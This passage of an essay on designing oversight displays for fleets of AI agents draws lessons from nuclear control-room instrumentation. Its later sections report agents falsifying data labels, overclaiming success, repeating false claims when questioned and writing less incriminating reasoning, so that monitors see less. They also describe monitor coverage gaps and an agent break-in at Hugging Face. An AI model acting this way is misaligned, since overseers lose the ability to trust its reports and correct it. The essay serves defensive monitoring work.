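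The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission made a similar calculation for a proposal to show operators which safety systems were bypassed or out of service. Its staff assumed that the display would cut operator errors by about 2% on average, and from this they calculated how much less often a reactor core would melt and how much less radiation the public would receive. Over the remaining lives of 71 reactors, the display would avoid 12,000 man-rem (a unit of radiation dose added up over everyone exposed) at a cost of $48.6 million, or roughly 250 man-rem per million dollars. A proposed design standard for control rooms, assumed to cut errors by 3% at 15 future reactors, would avoid 600 man-rem per million dollars. The agency gave both proposals medium priority and closed them without new requirements.

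In both cases, the weak point was the estimated effect on operators. The staff had detailed models of how often cores melt and what happens next, but they assumed this effect and acknowledged that the true figure could be very different. If the display of bypassed systems cut errors by 1% instead of 2%, its score would roughly halve. Someone who builds a display for agents may be able to measure the effect by staging the same simulated failure with and without a variable on the screen and counting how often overseers stop it.

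### A candidate set for agents

When the goal is to prevent serious harm, the procedure leads to about seven variables for a fleet with access to real systems.

| Variable | What the overseer would see | Reason to include it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions outside authorised scope | Attempts and successes, by system affected | Direct sign that an agent is working where it shouldn't |
| Credentials held | Agents with access that their task doesn't need | Shows the danger before an agent uses the access |
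| Irreversible actions pending | Deletions, payments and releases waiting to run | Last chance to prevent harm that nobody can undo |
| Outside communication | Messages and data leaving the organisation, and where they go | Nobody can recall data once an outsider has it |
| Spending | Present rate against the budget, and the agents spending most | Losses grow steadily, so there is time to act |
| Contact between agents | Agents starting other agents, and new shared files or channels | Errors and passwords can spread through the fleet |
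| Health of the monitoring | Share of activity covered, and time from flag to response | Shows whether a quiet screen means that all is well |

Stuck agents are not in the table, although they scored fairly high. They waste working time, which makes them the counterpart of Paulsen's condenser pressure, so they belong on a page about productivity. If a stuck agent could cause serious harm, for instance because it was supposed to close a security hole, the designer would have to count that harm as a separate failure.

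Error rates are also missing from this table because they are a poor measure of the harms it lists. *Agent observability*, a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), points out that a run can finish with no errors even though the agent called the wrong tool, worked from stale data or looped for ten minutes. Engineers still need error rates to keep the software running.

The display includes credentials held and irreversible actions pending because they let the overseer act before damage is done. Once an agent has deleted records, the overseer can only clean up. If an agent holds a live password it doesn't need, the overseer has time to fix that, provided someone has recorded which access each task requires. Irreversible actions are pending only if the platform holds them before they run. On a platform that executes everything immediately, the count would always be zero, and the designer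 would need to build the delay first.

Monitoring contact between agents can reveal harm that no single agent causes. Suppose one agent copies customers' addresses into a shared folder and a second publishes the folder's contents, both as instructed. Each has stayed within its permissions, but the addresses are now public. Separate readings for each agent would show nothing unusual, but an overseer might notice a new connection between a folder of customer data and an agent that publishes things. The problem is harder when the agents belong to different companies, because an overseer in one company can see only one side of the exchange. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (2026) describes failures that arise between agents and that no single organisation's controls can reach.

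Designers could easily forget to include the health of the monitoring as a variable, since it concerns the overseer's own equipment. The bypassed safety systems in the nuclear proposal and the database permissions, with their risk achievement worth of 46, are close parallels. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that a pilot assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found two gaps in Anthropic's internal monitoring. The monitoring didn't cover traffic from outside Claude Code, and it missed all calls to subagents, the agents that another agent starts to handle part of its task.

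OpenAI's reported gap is much smaller, at under 0.1% of traffic. In a fleet that makes a billion decisions a month, 0.1% would still be a million decisions. Carlucci and colleagues describe such gaps as concentrated in custom and local set-ups, so an overseer needs to know which agents the monitoring misses as well as how many.

Showing seven variables for each of 100 agents would require 700 values. The screen instead shows seven readings for the whole fleet and lists the agents responsible for any abnormal one. If space runs short, the designer can merge spending with irreversible actions, because large payments appear in both. Credentials held and actions outside scope also overlap, but merging them would hide the difference between harm an agent could do and something it has already done.

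### Comparison with proposals from 2025 and 2026

Partnership on AI's 2025 report *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* bases the need for detection on three factors. Stakes are how serious the consequences could be. Reversibility is how easily someone can undo the action. Affordances are what the agent's design lets it do, such as choosing its own tools or remembering earlier sessions.

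These factors correspond loosely to the terms of the formula. Stakes are the cost, and irreversibility raises the cost while leaving less time for a gain. Affordances affect frequency, since the report predicts subtler and more cascading failures from agents with more freedom. Because the factors have no numbers, a company can use them to decide which agents to watch most closely, but not to choose between a frequent minor problem and a rare disaster. The report's examples of irreversible actions are payments, deletions and sent messages, which match three of the seven variables. None of its three factors covers whether the monitoring itself is working.

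*Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's roadmap for its internal agents. The company measures coverage (the fraction of traffic it monitors), recall (the fraction of misaligned behaviour it catches) and time to response. All three describe how well the monitoring works, and an overseer who saw only these would know little about what the agents were doing. The roadmap addresses the agents' behaviour in a separate catalogue of threats, which treats agents like potentially disloyal employees and borrows from a standard database of attackers' techniques.

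Recall is also hard to display live, because nobody can count the cases the monitors missed. The team has to measure it in drills with planted test cases, so the screen can show only the result and date of the latest drill.

Google DeepMind analysed a million coding tasks and found that most flagged events came from agents misunderstanding a request or being overeager, without hostile intent. This supports choosing variables that measure what agents do, because a score for hostile intent could stay low while a well-meaning agent emptied a database.

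The roadmap also calls for automatically blocking the most dangerous actions before they run and reviewing low-risk, reversible ones later. As software takes over the blocking, it becomes less useful to show a human overseer pending irreversible actions and more useful to show whether the blocking software is working properly.

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how programs report their activity. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define common records for events such as creating an agent, invoking it, and executing a tool. AAIF describes the conventions as still experimental in mid-2026, so the names may change.

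With such records, a designer can calculate spending and count tool calls across agents from different suppliers. To establish whether an agent had authority for a tool call, someone also has to compare the record with the agent's task and permissions. However, *The Observability Gap in AI Agents* (Partnership on AI) found that today's agent frameworks don't consistently produce the records companies need for monitoring.

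AAIF's own advice comes closer to the candidate set. It recommends human review of any run that had external side effects, high costs, repeated retries, a missing verification step, a change of permissions or a message visible to users, among other triggers. It also recommends recording which agent started which, and checking whether the new agent inherited its parent's permissions. But these signs are meant for picking out individual runs, and a reviewer who reads runs one at a time could easily miss a pattern across twelve agents that share a password.

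Each of the seven variables has some support in recent work, but none of these proposals includes all seven, and none reports a test of whether overseers do better with its list.

### Unknown frequencies and unforeseen failures

One objection is that the ranking is more precise than the evidence allows. Nobody knows how often agents go outside their scope per 1,000 agent-hours, and a failure nobody has thought of gets no frequency and so no weight. Carlucci and colleagues make this argument about the worst cases. They argue that catastrophic loss of control has never happened, that no established method breaks it down into steps with probabilities, and that tests of what AI models are inclined to do are too immature to supply the numbers.

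The frequencies also change. Srikumar and Nguyen report that between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of agents' tools that act directly, for instance by editing files or making payments, rose from 27% to 65%. Counts from the start of that period would be a poor guide to frequencies at the end. Installing a new model can make old counts useless immediately.

Ranges are more honest than single numbers, and they often settle the decision anyway. Suppose the frequency of access outside scope could be ten times lower or higher than the estimate, runaway spending could be half or twice as frequent, and stuck agents are so common that the count is accurate to within 10%. With the costs and gains from before, the values become:

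| What the variable reveals | Frequency range | Value range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access outside scope | 0.002 to 0.2 | 0.12 to 12 |
| Runaway spending | 0.25 to 1 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Stuck agents | 18 to 22 | 0.32 to 0.40 |

Access outside scope could now rank first or last. If the screen had room for only one variable and the designer chose access outside scope, the worst loss compared with choosing spending would be 0.8 − 0.12 = 0.68. If the designer chose spending instead, the worst loss would be 12 − 0.2 = 11.8. Access outside scope is therefore the safer choice, even though nobody knows how often it happens.

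A long period without an event still leaves considerable uncertainty about its frequency. If an event has not occurred in *n* agent-hours, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit of its frequency at about 3/*n* per agent-hour, with 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 agents takes six weeks to complete 100,000 agent-hours. If no agent accesses anything outside its scope in that time, the frequency of such access could still be as high as 0.03 per 1,000 agent-hours, which is above the 0.02 in the original example. The rule assumes that the frequency stays constant, so the count of agent-hours starts again when the agents switch to a new model.

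Ranges don't help with failures that nobody has foreseen. For those, it is better to choose variables by function, as the nuclear regulators did. Srikumar and Nguyen make a similar argument against restricting agents instead of monitoring them. Restrictions alone work only if someone can predict the failures, while monitoring can handle the ones nobody predicted. A designer who ranks variables only by a list of predicted failures loses much of this benefit. Paulsen believes that her method also catches unexpected events because it covers every sub-goal needed for success. But the designer could miss a sub-goal, a weakness the method shares with the nuclear list.

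Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a way to search for hazards without any probabilities. It treats accidents as failures of control, and it has four steps:

1. Name the losses to avoid, the hazardous states that could lead to them, and the constraints that rule those states out.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who can command what and what feedback comes back.
3. Ask of each command how it could be unsafe: if nobody gives it, if somebody gives it when they shouldn't, if it comes too early or too late, or if it stops too soon or lasts too long.
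4. Work out how each of these situations could arise.

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to a generic AI developer whose own agents write its code. They listed eight hazards and six losses, which range from stolen intellectual property to loss of human control over the company's code and infrastructure. One hazard is that agents act faster than the people and software overseeing them can detect a problem and intervene. The corresponding constraint is that detection and intervention must be faster than the agent for any action that affects safety. A second constraint is to notice when the first isn't met and slow the agents down. The variable to display is therefore the time from flag to intervention, compared with the time an agent needs to do harm.

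The third and fourth steps identify unsafe commands and how they could come about. One example is the safety team shutting an agent down only after it has done the damage. This could happen because the warning waited in a queue or because the team had to follow a slow approval procedure. Nothing has broken in either case. Carlucci and colleagues set fault and event trees aside partly for this reason, since those methods trace accidents to failed parts and assume a clear triggering event. To catch the delay, the overseer would need to see something like the age of the oldest unanswered warning.

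Several other hazards match variables in the candidate set. Excess permissions correspond to credentials held, and relying on software alone to filter the monitoring data before it reaches a person corresponds to the health of the monitoring. No variable covers dependencies that prevent a safe shutdown or a return to an earlier version, although the shop's unacceptable outcomes included "agents that nobody can stop". A designer could add the date of the last successful shutdown test to the health of the monitoring.

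STPA doesn't shorten the list, however. Seven of the eight hazards can lead to loss of control over the code and infrastructure, so counting each hazard's links to losses does little to rank them. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank their hazards because any ranking from public information would look more quantitative than it was. They also acknowledge that different analysts would identify different hazards, and they used a language model to generate many of the scenarios. They haven't confirmed that the hazards occur in practice.

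A workable compromise is to list the functions using STPA or a goal tree, give each function one place on the screen whatever its score, and fill the remaining space using the formula with ranges. An unforeseen failure then still shows up if it threatens one of the functions. Carlucci and colleagues expect staff in busy organisations to gradually remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and the guaranteed places also protect against this. Access outside scope, for example, would stay on the screen even if none had been detected for six weeks.

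## Whether the displayed values can be trusted

Choosing the right variables helps only if the display shows correct values for them. Lapinsky and colleagues found the displays reliable enough at 12 of the 57 reactor units they reviewed. Nine systems showed wrong information that could have misled operators, and about 30% often froze. Several plants had told their operators not to use the display. Where the reviewers found false readings, they told the plant to switch the system off.

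The evaluators judged reliability by how much of the time the computer was running (at least 99%), how many errors and false alarms they saw during their visit, and what the operators thought of the display. They gave running time the least weight, since a computer can run continuously while showing wrong numbers. They also warned that operators who doubt a display look elsewhere for the same information, so the display adds to their work and they eventually ignore it.

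### From source to screen

A pressure reading goes through five steps on its way to an operator. A sensor measures the pressure, a computer samples the sensor at intervals, software combines the samples from several sensors, a calculation turns the result into a summary such as "coolant system intact", and the screen gives the summary a colour. In the online shop, the count of deleted customer records goes through much the same steps, with the database's log as the sensor. An error at any step carries through to the screen, often without any visible sign.

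When a pump is on standby, its flow meter should read zero, but the electronics drift and the signal can fall slightly below zero. Some displays made no allowance for readings below zero, so they marked a healthy instrument as faulty or showed a negative flow. The alarm for rising containment pressure typically comes on at 1 to 2.5 psi, and the control room drives it with a gauge that covers −5 to +10 psi. Some displays instead used a gauge that goes up to 60 psi, whose signal could vary between −2 and +2 psi when nothing was happening. That gauge could follow a severe accident but was too coarse to detect the start of one.

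At some plants, screens refreshed faster than the computer read the sensors, so operators could mistake an old number for a steady one. Overseers of agents can make the same mistake. Suppose a cloud provider updates its billing figures once an hour and the screen refreshes every five seconds. An agent that spends $50 a minute could run up $3,000 before the number changes. The screen should show when the source took the measurement, which may be much earlier than the last refresh.

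A completely frozen display can be hard to notice. *The Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems on Human-system Interfaces* (O'Hara, Gunther and Martinez-Guridi, 2010) describes a chemical plant where an overloaded computer stopped updating the screens. The operators kept moving valves while they waited for a response, until the valves were fully open or shut, which made the problem worse and led to an emergency shutdown. In a nuclear control room, the main alarm panel froze for over an hour. An operator discovered it only because a separate printer reported an alarm while the matching window on the panel stayed dark.

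Heavy use was a common trigger for display freezes at the plants Lapinsky and colleagues reviewed. A display might freeze just after an emergency shutdown, for instance, when operators need it most. One safeguard is to send a test signal from the source to the screen every minute and mark all readings on that route as out of date if the signal stops arriving.

Some displays averaged several sensors without checking whether each one worked. Suppose one of three pressure sensors sticks at 3,000 psi and the display warns when the average falls below 1,900 psi. The true pressure then has to fall below 1,350 psi before the warning appears, because (3,000 + 1,350 + 1,350) ÷ 3 = 1,900.

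Averages can also mislead when every sensor works. Several boiling-water reactors averaged all their water-level instruments, although some were calibrated for hot coolant and others for cold. A designer makes the same mistake by averaging the success rates of agents from two suppliers when the suppliers define success differently.

At the St. Lucie plant in Florida in 2006, a software error made the calculated feedwater flow slightly too low, which made the calculated reactor power too low as well. O'Hara and colleagues report that the operator relied on the calculated power and raised the actual power above the licensed limit.

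Other calculations left something out. One alarm for loss of coolant compared the water pumped into the system with the water drawn off, but the programmers had forgotten the water that goes to the pump seals and the small leaks every plant has, so the alarm was always lit. Some reactivity alarms, meant to show that the reactor had failed to shut down when it should, did not check whether there had been a demand for a shutdown, so they stayed lit whenever power was above about 3 to 5%. They would have been correct after a real demand, but by then operators might have been ignoring them for months. Another display kept all its main alarms off until the reactor had shut down. Its operators had never seen a false alarm and thought the display was very reliable.

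Some displays used the same highlighting for a reading that had failed its checks and for one that had crossed its alarm limit, so operators couldn't tell from the highlighting whether to distrust the instrument or act on the reading. At one plant, a main user of the display believed that a certain colour meant there were too few valid readings to judge a safety function, when it meant that the function was in jeopardy.

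People could also put wrong values on the screen by hand. On some systems, anyone with a terminal, even in a corporate office miles away, could replace a sensor's reading with a typed number, and the screen didn't show which values had been typed. Removing a broken sensor took a short form and a few keystrokes at some plants, but at others it required new computer chips, and the display could keep showing bad data for months.

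### Checking readings against each other

Lapinsky and colleagues describe a simple way to validate a group of sensors that measure the same thing. The software first rejects any reading outside the range the instrument can produce. It then averages the rest, rejects any reading too far from that average, and averages again.

Suppose four sensors measure the coolant pressure, their range is 0 to 3,000 psi, and the limit for disagreement is 100 psi. The range check excludes one reading, and the remaining three average 2,150 psi.

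| Sensor | Reading (psi) | Range check | Distance from 2,150 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3,100 | Fails | – | Rejected |
| B | 2,240 | Passes | 90 | Kept |
| C | 2,230 | Passes | 80 | Kept |
| D | 1,980 | Passes | 170 | Rejected |

The validated pressure is the average of B and C, 2,235 psi. A plain average of all four readings would have been about 2,388 psi, above the pressure at which the relief valve at Three Mile Island opened.

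The limit for disagreement has to be fixed in advance rather than calculated from the readings themselves. With so few sensors, a rule that rejects any reading more than two standard deviations from the average would never reject anything. One of *n* readings can lie at most (*n* − 1)/√*n* standard deviations from their average, which is 1.5 for four readings.

A bad enough reading can also pull the average away from the good ones. If sensor D had read 1,400, the average of B, C and D would have been about 1,957. All three readings would have been more than 100 psi from that average, so the software would have rejected every sensor. Comparing each reading with the middle one, 2,230, solves this, because B and C are within 10 psi of it and only D is far off. But no such rule helps if two of the three sensors fail in the same way, because the working sensor then looks like the faulty one.

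O'Hara and colleagues distinguish readings that the validation software has confirmed, readings it has rejected, and readings it can't settle. The screen should mark the unsettled readings, because a plausible number with no marking looks confirmed.

Measurements of different quantities can also be checked against each other. Suppose a tank has one pipe in and one pipe out, and the display calculates the inflow from the measured level and outflow. If the level sensor drifts upwards, the calculated inflow rises too. The numbers are consistent, and the tank appears to be filling because more water is coming in. If a third sensor measures the inflow directly, the display shows the level rising while inflow and outflow stay equal, so the operator can tell that at least one reading is wrong.

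O'Hara and colleagues cite an experiment by Reising and Sanderson in which 44 students diagnosed faults in a simulated pasteurising plant. Half used a graphic that showed how the quantities were related, and half used an ordinary diagram of pipes and instruments. Only the students who had the graphic and a full set of sensors diagnosed more than half of the faults correctly. Those who had the same graphic with some values calculated rather than measured did worst. Professional operators might do better, and a real plant is far more complicated. O'Hara and colleagues suggest marking which values are measured and which are calculated, though they knew of no test showing that this helps.

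Merging many readings into one picture increases the damage a single fault can do. In one reviewed study, a graphic built from 35 sensors generally helped people detect and diagnose faults, but a single failed sensor distorted the whole shape. On separate gauges, the other 34 readings would have remained usable. A single "fleet health" score for agents would have the same weakness.

### When to show the worst value

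Cold water can crack a reactor vessel that is under high pressure. The temperature limits in the emergency procedures applied to each coolant loop separately, and the coldest loop was what mattered, but some displays used the average of all four. With three loops at 540°F and one at 300°F, the average is 480°F. If the limit were 350°F, the display would show a temperature 130 degrees above the limit while one loop was 50 degrees below it.

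A fleet average makes a single bad agent even harder to see. Suppose 100 agents each delete about 20 test records a minute, and the average moves between 15 and 25 over the day as the work changes. If one agent starts deleting 300 a minute, the fleet average rises from 20 to 22.8, which is within its daily range. In a fleet of 1,000, it would rise to 20.28.

The highest value would have risen from about 20 to 300, but it can hide a small change across many agents. If a faulty update makes all 100 agents delete 26 records a minute instead of 20, the highest value rises by only 6, which could be one busy agent, while the fleet deletes 600 more records a minute. The right figure to display depends on how the harm arises, for example from one agent or from many together.

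| How harm comes about | What to show | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent can cause it alone | The worst agent, by name | Deletions on a live database |
| Small amounts add up | The total | Spending |
| One weak safeguard is enough | The weakest safeguard | The backup with the oldest successful test |
| Many agents drift together | The average or the middle value | Time taken per task after a model update |

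Monitoring coverage, the share of agent traffic that the monitors read, belongs in the third row. If 100 agents produce equal traffic and the monitors read 99% of it, they might miss a little of every agent's work or all of one agent's work. The lowest coverage of any agent distinguishes these cases, while the average is 99% in both. An average can also leave out agents that have stopped reporting, so a count such as "97 of 100 agents reporting" should appear beside it.

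The worst value is more sensitive to faulty instruments than the average. Some reactor displays used the highest of many temperature readings at the top of the core, and one faulty sensor that read too high was enough to make the displayed value wrong. The readings therefore need validating before the software picks the worst one.

Software that checks an agent's readings for errors has to compare several measurements of that same agent. The four pressure sensors measured the same water, so a reading far from the others was probably an error. Readings across a fleet come from different agents, and the agent whose reading is far from the others may be the one doing harm. Software that rejected outliers across the fleet would remove that agent from the screen.

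### The instruments that measure agents

An overseer can learn about an agent's work from several sources, some more independent of the agent than others. One source is the reasoning that some models write out before they act, called the chain of thought, which may indicate what the agent intends.

| Source | What produces it | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logs of the systems the agent touches | The database, payment system or network | Show what happened but seldom why |
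| The trace | The platform that runs the agent | Can miss what a script does after the agent starts it |
| Visible reasoning | The agent's model | May be missing, unreadable or untrue |
| The agent's report | The agent's model | Depends on the agent's own account of its work |
| AI-written summary | A second model that reads the trace or the report | Can leave out the important step |
| Automated monitor | Software, often a second model | Misses some harm and flags some harmless work |

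Agreement between two sources adds confidence only if the sources are independent, so that one can be wrong when the other is right. Suppose agents wrongly claim success in 10% of tasks. If a checker examines the finished work and misses 10% of those false claims, they get past it in 1% of tasks. If it reads only the agents' reports, the figure could be close to 10%. A dashboard has the same problem when it counts finished tasks from agents' reports and subtracts that count from the total to get the unfinished ones. The two numbers will always add up to the total, even when the reports are wrong.

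Taking a majority vote among the sources would also be a mistake. In the shop, the agent reports that it has cleaned up the test database, and a summary based on that report repeats the claim. But the live database's log shows 300 customer orders disappearing every minute. The log is the only correct source, and it would lose the vote two to one. The display should give the most weight to the source the agent has the least influence over, and show the overseer that the sources disagree.

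The error rate of agents' reports can change greatly from one model to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test by Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models. In a simulated research task, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in 17 of 10,000. A company that had measured how far to trust its agents' reports would have had to repeat the measurement when it switched models.

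Apollo cautioned that the low rate was weak evidence of good behaviour, because Astra often wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested. Astra answered some follow-up questions by repeating the false claims to a person or withholding a correction, so asking an agent whether its report is true is a poor check.

Smaller exaggerations are much more common. OpenAI reran 54,218 of its own past coding tasks with simulated tools, and its monitor flagged low-severity misbehaviour in 13.6% of Astra's runs and 19.5% of Sol's. The company lists overstated confidence and overclaimed success as typical of this level. The flags cover other behaviour too, but a column of "completed" tasks based on agents' reports would probably overstate how many were finished.

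A summary of an agent's work can be accurate in every sentence and still omit the one command that mattered, and the overseer can't tell from the summary. To measure how often this happens, the team has to compare a random sample of summaries with the full traces. If it checks 100 summaries and finds no serious omissions, the true rate could still be as high as 3% (by the rule of three, at 95% confidence), or 30 a day for a fleet that produces 1,000 summaries daily.

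Each summary should link to the steps it describes. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes a similar approach in an OpenAI report on misbehaving agents. OpenAI printed plain-language interpretations of the agents' reasoning beside the original, presumably because readers would have struggled with the original alone.

**Automated monitors.** A monitor can miss harm or flag harmless work. OpenAI scores monitors by multiplying the share of bad cases they catch by the share of harmless cases they clear. A monitor that gets both right 90% of the time scores 0.81, and one that flags everything scores zero. But a monitor that catches 99% and clears 82% also scores about 0.81, so anyone who relies on a monitor needs both rates to know how many bad cases it misses and how many harmless ones it flags.

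The rates also depend on how misbehaviour is judged. In one of OpenAI's tests, the monitor had to judge whether an agent had obtained the user's consent. When the company reviewed the monitor's apparent misses by hand, most were disagreements between the monitor and the grading software, for instance about which file operation had required consent.

OpenAI's monitor rates behaviour from 0 to 4, where 4 means that an action seems to be part of a broader plan against the user's or company's wishes. Outside artificial tests, every level 4 flag so far has been false. The level can still be useful, since a real case may be very rare, but an overseer who sees a level 4 flag should know about the earlier false ones.

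More information doesn't always make a monitor more accurate. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) describes a small monitor that caught some violations when given only a model's answer, but judged the same violations acceptable when also given the model's reasoning. A team could run a second monitor that is given only the agents' actions, and have the display show where the two monitors' verdicts differ.

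### Visible reasoning as a fading instrument

Davies and Bearman list five conditions for visible reasoning to be useful to a monitor:

1. The reasoning exists, and the model needs it for complex work.
2. People can read it.
3. It reflects what the model actually computed.
4. The monitor catches harmful behaviour.
5. The monitor does better with the reasoning than with actions alone.

If several conditions fail at once, the trouble started with the earliest one on the list. The second and third are easy to confuse. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes treating a drop in legibility, meaning whether a person can read and follow the reasoning, as an early warning that monitoring is getting harder. But a high legibility score doesn't establish that the reasoning is true.

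When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what the reasoning contains. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind has said that its Gemini 4 Argon is also more challenging to monitor than past models, but that its reasoning is still legible and informative.

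OpenAI tested monitors that saw only a model's reasoning, only its actions, or both. When the monitors saw only the reasoning, they did worse with Astra than with Sol at most reasoning lengths, and they generally did worse when they saw both. They did better with Astra than with Sol when they saw only the actions. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to Astra's shorter reasoning, which was also empty or nearly empty more often. In several tests the gap largely closed when Astra reasoned at greater length, but in two it remained.

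OpenAI notes that its findings on evasion come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra respected security limits better than Sol in other tests. However, the decline also appeared in OpenAI's ordinary tests, where the model had no such instructions. The ordinary results matter more for a display because most agents in a fleet are doing ordinary work. Across OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read the reasoning still did substantially better than those that saw only actions, so it would be premature to stop reading it.

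Falling flag counts are harder to interpret when a model is less readable. In the rerun of 54,218 tasks, the monitor gave Astra 34 flags at level 3 or above and Sol 73. Astra may have behaved better, or the monitor may have seen less of what it did. If both models had misbehaved equally often and every flag was correct, the monitor's catch rate would have had to fall by 53%, for example from 80% of Sol's cases to 37% of Astra's. The other tests make some real improvement likely, but the flags alone can't establish how much. A graph of flags should also show when the agents changed models and the monitor's catch rate in the latest test of each model.

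Comparing suppliers is harder still. Davies and Bearman found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish some measurements related to the five conditions, but none publishes a full set, and their methods differ. An overseer whose agents use models from all three can't assume that a score means the same thing for each.

When an agent's reasoning is empty, a monitor that reads only the reasoning will find nothing suspicious, and a simple display would turn green. Green should mean that the monitor read enough to judge and found nothing suspicious. The display needs one marking for agents whose reasoning was missing or too short to judge, and another for agents that no monitor is reading. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI believes its monitoring of visible reasoning would probably have caught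 them, but that monitoring wasn't running at the time.

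## How displays prevent or cause diagnostic errors

An overseer can have correct readings and still misjudge what is happening, as the operators at Three Mile Island did when they explained each warning sign separately. A display makes this mistake less likely if it groups the signs that contradict the overseer's explanation, and more likely if it scatters them or draws attention elsewhere.

### How a diagnosis goes wrong

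The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described an operator's decision as a series of stages between noticing a signal and acting on it. Westinghouse, a reactor manufacturer, adapted his model to study how crews used safety displays. The company grouped the stages into detect, interpret, control and feedback (Dick, 1983, *Meeting Summary, Westinghouse Report WCAP-10170*). These nearly match the overseer's steps of detecting, diagnosing, intervening and checking. The main difference is that detection includes identifying the state of the plant, while interpretation covers what that state implies, which goals matter now and what strategy to follow.

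The model also includes shortcuts, where a person responds to a familiar signal in a practised way without thinking. This saves time as long as the signal has its usual cause. Cutting the water when the level looked high was arguably such a shortcut.

Fixation means holding on to a first explanation despite evidence against it. Suppose the overseer of the online shop sees live records disappearing and attributes this to a clean-up that a colleague planned for this week. The clean-up job isn't running, so the overseer assumes that the colleague started it by hand. The deletions come from an agent's account, so the colleague must have given the work to an agent. They include last month's orders, so the colleague must have widened the job. If each assumption has a 30% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is less than 3%. An overseer who sees the signs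 one at a time may never notice how many assumptions the explanation needs.

Fixation gets worse when people can see only a small part of a system at a time. David Woods called this the keyhole effect, a term that Braseth and Fernandes (2024) use in *Overview Displays for Nuclear Control Rooms*. When computer workstations replaced the wall panels of older control rooms, operators could no longer see the whole plant at once and had to move from page to page. If each agent in a fleet of 100 has its own page and the overseer spends 20 seconds on each, checking them all takes about 33 minutes. Overseers don't have time for that in an emergency, so they open only the pages that their current explanation of the problem suggests.

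The overseer can also make a diagnostic error after acting. If a screen changes an agent's status to "stopped" when someone presses the stop button, it shows only that the command was sent, as the relief-valve light did, and the overseer may move on while the deletions continue.

### Naming the event or responding to the symptoms

Emergency procedures differ in how much diagnosis they require before the crew can act. An event-based procedure has separate instructions for each kind of accident, so the crew must first identify the accident. A symptom-based procedure has instructions based on the readings, so the crew can act without first identifying the cause.

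In the shop, event-based instructions would have one page for a stolen password, one for a colleague's clean-up and one for an agent on the wrong database. Suppose orders disappear at 300 a minute, and the overseer takes ten minutes to diagnose the cause and is right 70% of the time. A wrong diagnosis adds another ten minutes. The average loss is then 0.7 × 3,000 + 0.3 × 6,000 = 3,900 orders. A symptom-based rule might block all deletions on the live database whenever records disappear outside an approved job. If that takes one minute, the shop loses 300 orders, whichever of the three causes is responsible.

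The rule works because blocking deletions causes little disruption. If the only available control took the whole database offline, the shop would stop selling every time a colleague forgot to register a clean-up, and the overseer would have good reason to look for the cause first. Symptom-based procedures also require someone to have already found a response that is safe for every likely cause. To finish the repair, the overseer still has to discover that twelve agents have read the same password. Likewise, when a tube bursts in a steam generator, the crew must find out which generator is leaking before isolating it. Responding to symptoms first gives people time to diagnose the cause and reduces the damage if they get it wrong.

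### The Westinghouse tests

In 1980 and 1981, while developing its own safety display, Westinghouse tested two prototypes for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the US electricity industry's research body. According to the official record of *Evaluation of safety-parameter display concepts*, licensed operators on a retraining course faced seven simulated accidents. Woods, then at Westinghouse, later described the results in the analysis that Dick attached to his summary.

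Crews easily detected the first failure but had trouble with subsequent failures and their own mistakes. Woods linked these problems to poor feedback about the effects of the crew's actions. Crews that misidentified the state of the plant or had difficulty carrying out an action generally did not correct the problem before the test ended. When they did, it was usually after the instructor stepped in or after a delay of up to eight minutes.

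Several crews caught such errors with the Westinghouse prototype. In one test, the crew had cut off the water to a faulty steam generator. An operator then started another pump to refill the healthy generators, and the supervisor saw on the safety display that it was also sending water to the faulty one. In another test, an operator misread a gauge on the main panel and reported that the faulty generator was empty, but a colleague saw on the display that it still held water. In both tests, the crew had little reason to check because it believed the matter was already settled.

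The Westinghouse prototype accounted for 63% of all consultations and over 80% of the successful ones. Operators found what they needed on 36 of the 40 times they consulted it. These figures work out to about 23 consultations of the other prototype, Panel A, about eight of them successful. Almost 30% of all consultations failed, most of them on Panel A.

Panel A's design explains much of the difference. It updated its data every 30 seconds, averaged them over another 30 and took 10 seconds to respond. Its trend graphs used logarithmic scales, which hid peaks, low points and rates of change. As a result, one graph did not show a relief valve opening, though it might have with a different scale. Operators mostly ignored the graphs and read the latest number instead. Woods attributed some of these faults to compromises in building the prototype and warned that they obscured how useful the concept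 might have been. On the Westinghouse panel, the page that crews used most often and most effectively combined many readings into one picture of the plant's status.

The tests leave the main question open, because Woods did not statistically compare crews with and without a display. He said the retraining course limited the design of the experiment and crews responded to the same accident in different ways. His count of uncorrected errors also excludes errors that crews corrected with the Westinghouse panel, so it can't be used to compare performance with and without a display. Without the display, the supervisor who noticed the misdirected water might still have found it on an ordinary gauge a minute later.

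Westinghouse also had an interest in the outcome. It told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1983 that its display needed no further tests with operators to qualify. The commission's staff provisionally accepted the early tests as a basis for the design but thought the finished display might need more testing.

### The Idaho experiment

The Idaho National Engineering Laboratory made the comparison that Westinghouse lacked. For *Interactive Simulator Evaluation for CRT-Generated Displays*, Blackman and Gilmore (1984) recruited 20 current or former operators of a research reactor, who averaged about nine years' experience. Each tried to stabilize a simulated plant after six different faults, including a burst steam-generator tube, a loss of coolant pumps and a stuck relief valve.

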